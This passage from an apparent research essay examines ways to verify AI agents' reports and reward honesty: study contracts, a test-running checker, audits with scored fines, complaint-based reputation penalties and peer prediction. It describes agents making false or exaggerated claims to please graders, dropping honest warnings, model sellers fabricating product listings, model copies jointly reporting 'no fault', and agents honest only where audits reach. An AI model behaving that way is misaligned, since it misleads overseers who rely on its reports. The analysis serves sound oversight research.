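One way to set that limit is to list the required evidence before the agent starts. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose this for agents that run computational experiments. A person approves a "study contract" that specifies the data, the comparisons, the expected runs, the evidence each claim needs and the allowed scope of the conclusions. The agent can propose changes but can't approve them. If the contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the agent must account for all 24, including the four that failed.

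A contract also makes some omissions checkable. Suppose two studies produce identical files, and both lack a certain results file. If one study's contract required that file and the other's didn't, only one study is incomplete, but a reviewer who sees only the files can't tell which.

Waks and Glocker tried the idea on eight pairs of studies, each with a sound version and one with a planted fault. A program that compared each study with its contract caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Eighteen language models judged the studies without the contracts and flagged 104 of the 144 faulty cases. They flagged 101 of the 108 cases in which the files contradicted each other, for example when the compared methods had received unequal training budgets. But only two of the 18 models flagged a missing description of how the data had been split, and only one flagged a missing results file.

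The comparison favored the program, which had the contract and a rule written for the particular fault. The models had neither and were told to abstain if they lacked information. They abstained on 32 faulty cases, gave no usable answer on eight, and never called a faulty study sound. The researchers also wrote all the test cases, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The results fit the argument that reviewers can't notice a gap without knowing what should be there, but they don't show that programs are better reviewers than models.

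A contract for the migration could require a test run of the export and listings of the shared directory from before and after the work. Missing evidence could then limit what the agent may claim, without a penalty. In Waks and Glocker's scheme, researchers who have not validated a study at an outside site can still claim a benchmark result but not a result that holds across sites. Similarly, an agent that did not provide the directory listings could claim that the migration's tests pass but not that the migration left other services alone. The contract helps least with side effects that nobody foresaw, since nobody would have required evidence about them.

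### A checker that keeps an unresolved remainder

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a checker that draws up its own list of requirements. A language model reads the task, without seeing the agent's work or its account of it, and lists the conditions that the finished work must meet. This stops an agent from shrinking its job to "the provided tests pass". Other models propose a way to test each condition, run the test in a copy of the finished environment and review the result. An ordinary program then combines the results into one of five verdicts:

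- Verified: every condition holds, on conclusive evidence.
- Supported: every condition holds, but some of the evidence is limited.
- Partial: every test that could run succeeded, but at least one necessary test could not run.
- Unverified: a test or review failed to finish, or only the agent's own log backs the result.
- Refuted: conclusive evidence shows that a required condition fails.

Unlike a single "unverifiable" verdict, the "partial" verdict distinguishes a missing snapshot from a mistake by the agent. It also comes with a record of which tests could not run.

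When the system chooses among several attempts at a task, it ranks them by how well they meet the task's requirements and ignores the agent's other claims, so an honest warning can't lower an attempt's rank even if nobody can check it. A designer could similarly apply the unverifiability penalty only to questions the task requires the agent to answer. If "Did the tests pass?" were such a question, "Testing went well" would still lose 0.2, while a volunteered deletion notice would lose nothing. But if the agent also had to answer "Did you change anything outside the project folder?", which a careful user would want to ask, an honest answer that nobody could check would again lose points.

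Sun and colleagues tested the checker on 89 command-line tasks, with five recorded attempts at each. It ranked a successful attempt first on 80 tasks, counting a tie as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed. A checker that used the same model but only read transcripts did so on 74. On 53 tasks, all five attempts had passed or all had failed, so the two checkers could differ only on the other 36, where they scored 30 and 24. The transcript checker's developers had reported about 78 of 89 with a different model and scoring method, so the advantage of running tests may be smaller than these results suggest.

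The checker also helped an agent that could consult it while working:

| Benchmark | Solved alone | Solved with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 63 of 87 | 73 of 87 |
| CyberGym, security tasks | 37 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

Each task had one run with the checker and one without, and the checker made the work take about ten times as long.

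The checker made familiar mistakes. In one task, the agent had to rank documents by similarity and name the fifth. The checker verified the agent's wrong answer because it matched the agent's own recorded calculation. In another attempt at the same task, the output showing a software version was missing from the log. The checker took this as proof of the wrong version and refuted correct work, even though its rules require conclusive evidence for a refutation. A stronger model in the same roles avoided both errors.

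### Checking a few reports thoroughly

Full disk snapshots would let a developer check many claims that ordinary logs can't settle, but keeping snapshots of every training run may be too expensive. The developer could instead audit a random sample of runs and penalize the agent for any false claim found. Suppose a false claim gains 1 point from a grader that gives higher scores to good news, and the developer audits 5% of runs. A penalty of F points then lowers the agent's score by 0.05F on average, so F must exceed 20 to outweigh the gain from the false claim.

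That fine also applies to honest mistakes. An agent that is 80% sure of a claim is wrong one time in five, so its expected fine is 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.2. This equals the unverifiability penalty in the earlier examples, so if the claim is a warning that no grader rewards, the agent again scores better by leaving it out. Rarer audits don't help, because halving the audit rate means doubling the fine, which leaves the expected fine unchanged.

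Auditors can treat cautious agents more fairly by scoring the probability the agent states. Suppose the fine is 20 times the Brier score, which is the squared gap between that probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). The table compares the average fines under this rule and the fixed fine, assuming auditors apply the fixed fine as if every claim were stated as fact.

| Agent's credence | Probability it states | Average cost of fixed fine | Average cost of scored probability |
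|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The liar in the last row receives the same penalty either way. The penalty for the 80% claim falls only slightly, but the penalties for warnings about unlikely dangers fall much more, and those are the warnings a fixed penalty would eliminate. Honest forecasts still incur some penalty, so the developer would again need to require a probability for each item on a fixed list.

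Exaggeration is harder to deter than outright lying. Suppose the other grader's bonus rises steadily with the stated probability of good news, reaching 1 point at 100%. If the auditor multiplies the squared gap by K, the agent scores best by stating its credence plus 10/K, capped at 100%. At K = 20, it overstates by 50 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 percentage points requires K = 200.

Large fines can also lose their effect in training because GRPO usually divides score differences by the standard deviation within each group of attempts. Suppose the developer audits either all the attempts at a task or none, half the attempts in each group make a false claim, and the attempts are otherwise equal. Attempts with a false claim score 1 point more than the others in an unaudited group and, with a fine of 20, 19 points less in an audited group. The division makes these two differences the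 same size, so if 95% of groups are unaudited, training rewards false claims far more often than it penalizes them. Raising the fine to 1,000 would not change this. The developer would have to skip the division or give audited groups much more weight.

### Learning from complaints

People sometimes discover later that a claim was false. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty that uses only their complaints. In their simulated marketplace, language models write product listings and compete for sales. Under competitive pressure, the models' fabrication rates were 63% to 80%, even when they were told to be honest. The platform can't check the products. It can only count buyers' complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers by mistake.

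An obvious response is to lower a seller's reputation in proportion to the complaints against it. Suppose 5% of an honest seller's buyers complain by mistake, and the penalty is three times the complaint rate. If reputation runs from 0 to 1, the seller loses 0.15 each round. If it also regains half of its missing reputation each round, it settles at 0.70, where losses and gains balance. A smaller penalty would hurt the honest seller less but also deter fewer liars.

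The researchers' alternative, CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty), ignores complaints up to a tolerance τ:

penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's current reputation, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The researchers set τ at about 7.5%, slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints. The honest seller, with a 5% complaint rate, is then not penalized, while a seller with 20% is penalized for the 12.5 points above τ. The factor 1 + λr makes complaints count more against trusted sellers, because the researchers assumed, without measuring it, that buyers scrutinize those sellers less. With λ at 3.6, a top-rated seller receives 4.6 times the penalty of a seller with no reputation for the same excess.

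| Reputation rule | Sales kept by honest sellers |
|---|---|
| Penalty proportional to complaints | 91% |
| CARP without the tolerance band | 89% |
| Three established reputation rules | 96% |
| CARP | 100% |

CARP also had the best combined score for protecting buyers and honest sellers with all four models in the study. But the penalty alone hardly changed what the models wrote. Fabrication fell only when the researchers followed a drop in reputation with a note telling the model to reverse whatever it had just changed. When the note stayed in place for later rounds, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open-weight models and by 17 and 34 points for two closed ones. The models received no training during the experiment. In reinforcement learning, the update would connect the penalty with the behavior, so the note might be unnecessary, but the study didn't test this.

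A tolerance band also leaves room for some lying. If 30% of misled buyers and 5% of satisfied buyers complain, a seller that misleads 10% of its buyers gets a complaint rate of 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%, just low enough to avoid the penalty. Models told to exploit the band overshot it and lost reputation. A model trained against the penalty for thousands of steps might learn to stay within the band.

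### Could user corrections play this part?

Users of coding agents produce a similar signal. SWE-chat contains hundreds of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded. But an agent's report may have only one reader, whereas a marketplace seller has many buyers, and a tolerance band can only be applied to a rate. Suppose users wrongly correct 5% of an honest agent's reports. Over 20 reports, there is a 26% chance of at least two wrong corrections, which would put the rate at 10% or more, outside the band. Over 1,000 reports, the chance that the rate exceeds 7.5% is below one in a thousand. User corrections could help developers evaluate a version of a model or one type of claim, but they are too noisy to score a single report.

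Users also notice some falsehoods more readily than others. They soon discover that tests fail, but they may not notice for months that an index file is missing, and they can hardly correct a claim as vague as "testing went well". An agent trained on corrections would learn to prefer claims that users can't easily refute, as agents also do under a mismatch penalty. Counting complaints about omissions, such as "you didn't tell me that the script deleted files", would help when the user eventually discovers the omission.

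Users could call honest warnings of a 30% risk wrong 70% of the time. No sensible tolerance band would allow for that many corrections, so developers should count corrections only against claims stated as fact. They should score warnings and other forecasts by comparing the stated probabilities with how often the predicted events happen.

Setting the band is another problem. Yang, Wang and colleagues use the sellers with the fewest complaints to estimate the rate of mistaken complaints, which works if near-honest sellers make up the largest group. Developers with only one model have no such group, but they could measure how often users wrongly correct claims that the logs confirm.

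### Scoring a report against another agent's report

Product reviews often can't be checked against later evidence, since nobody establishes how good a restaurant really was. For such cases, *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed peer prediction, which scores a reviewer by how well their report predicts another reviewer's.

Their numerical example also applies to two agents, A and B, that separately inspect a migrated database. Half of all migrations are sound. An inspector finds no fault in 85% of the sound ones and in 45% of the faulty ones. If A finds a fault, the migration is 79% likely to be faulty, but B still has a 54% chance of finding no fault. So if the agents were rewarded for agreeing, A would do better to report no fault.

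In peer prediction, the designer converts A's report into a forecast of B's report. If A reports a fault, the forecast gives B a 54% chance of saying "no fault". If A reports no fault, that chance is 71%. A's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what B actually says. Assuming that B is honest, A's average scores after finding a fault are:

| A's report | Chance that B says "no fault", according to the forecast | A's average score |
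|---|---|---|
| "Fault" | 54% | 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69 |
| "No fault" | 71% | 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75 |

An honest report scores higher because it produces a more accurate forecast. This also holds when A finds nothing, where an honest report averages −0.60 and a false alarm averages −0.66. The designer must know the probabilities in advance but never needs to find out whether the migration was sound.

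The method assumes that B is honest. If both agents always say "no fault", each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, whereas honest agents average −0.63. When both are honest, neither gains by changing its behavior alone, so honesty can last. But with these numbers, once B hides more than about a fifth of the faults it finds, A scores better by also hiding the faults it finds.

Copies of one model are especially likely to end up always reporting "no fault". They share the same habits, so if earlier training has made the model less likely to report bad news, both inspectors may already be hiding more than a fifth of the faults. Training with peer prediction would then push them toward reporting "no fault" every time. Copies also tend to overlook the same things, so they can agree when both are wrong.

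Even different models can coordinate on something trivial. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) study students who grade each other's essays. If all the graders base their marks on length and spelling mistakes, which they can see at a glance, they agree with one another without having to read the essays properly. The paper proves that if a scheme calculates rewards from the reports alone, without advance knowledge of how honest evaluations are distributed, it cannot guarantee that honest evaluation is the most rewarding outcome for everyone. Two agents inspecting a migration could similarly agree that it is fine because the script ended without an error message.

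Audits avoid this problem. Gao and colleagues consider a simple rule that pays a grader for agreeing with a trusted evaluator on a random sample of essays and pays a fixed amount for the rest. Honest grading can then be a grader's best strategy, whatever the other graders do. To their surprise, this rule needed fewer trusted evaluations than the combinations of audits and peer prediction they examined. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), a later paper on comparing such schemes, treats shared cues that take little effort to observe as a potentially strong objection to peer prediction, because they are common in practice.

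Peer prediction may still be useful for judgements that no audit can settle. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate language models and reports that it resists deception. The method scores a model by how much its answer helps other models predict a third model's answer. It is less useful for the deletion notice, because a second agent could predict or confirm the deletion only if it had seen the shared directory before and after the script ran. A developer who can arrange that can save the two directory listings instead.

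### What feedback can't guarantee

These methods reward an agent for claims that some evidence eventually bears on, and developers have to hope that the agent is equally honest about its other claims. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on an agent's behavior can't guarantee that it is.

In one model, an agent answers questions about its environment, and an evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. Some facts are latent, meaning the evaluator can't observe them directly. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable, while an "evaluation simulator" gives the answer it expects the evaluator to consider most probable.

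Suppose developers train an agent to say whether code is correct, and a human engineer labels every training example accurately. The agent later sees code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. An honest agent would call the code faulty, while an agent that simulates the engineer's judgment would call it correct. Both would have given the same answers throughout training, so no reward based on those answers could have favored one over the other.

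Friedl and colleagues prove two results about agents that earn the highest possible reward in training:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every such agent is a simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method has no preference among such agents, it may produce a simulator.

The proofs assume that each question is about the value of one variable, that the agent and evaluator describe the world with the same variables, and that the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes. The result about predictable mistakes also assumes that the agent's answer affects only its reward, and that result holds for almost all such environments.

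When the evaluator is perfect in training, the proof shows only that a simulator is possible, not how likely it is. Real training starts from a model with existing tendencies, which may make honesty more or less likely than simulation. The result about predictable mistakes should worry developers more, because it shows that no honest agent earns the highest reward in that case.

A checker that marks a claim as contradicted whenever evidence is missing makes predictable mistakes, so an agent can learn never to report a deletion that wasn't logged. Users also make predictable mistakes, because they overlook side effects that aren't obvious. Their corrections would be safer if their errors were random, since Friedl and colleagues note that unpredictable errors may leave honesty as the best policy. In peer prediction, another agent takes the evaluator's place. If that agent is a copy of the first,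 the first can easily predict its blind spots because it shares them.

Separating evidence from judgement and auditing with full snapshots can avoid such mistakes in training, so only the possibility result applies to these two methods. An agent that is honest everywhere can earn the same reward as one that is honest only where a log or snapshot might expose a false claim. Hidden audits reduce this problem on tasks like those in training, because the agent can't tell which reports the developers will check. They give the agent no such reason to be honest on a user's computer if it can tell that nobody keeps snapshots there.

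The calculations behind penalties and peer prediction also assume that the agent expects a reward or penalty for the report it is writing. As Friedl and colleagues point out, a deployed language model usually gets no reward for an honest answer, so training has to instill a habit of honesty that lasts without rewards.

The proofs concern single answers and don't directly cover stated probabilities. Those seem likely to have a similar ambiguity, since an agent could state either its own confidence or the confidence justified by the checker's records. For the deletion notice, the first might be 95% and the second 50%.

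A training method falls outside the possibility result if it reliably prefers honest agents for reasons other than their reward. Reference anchoring might do this if the starting model is already honest, although it compares the trained model with the starting model only on training examples. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal activations, to provide feedback. The experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* give some reason to try this, because models that had stopped answering honestly still distinguished true from false cases internally. A developer who rewarded agents for agreeing with a reading of their activations would have to check whether training had made them more honest or only changed the activations the reading depends on.
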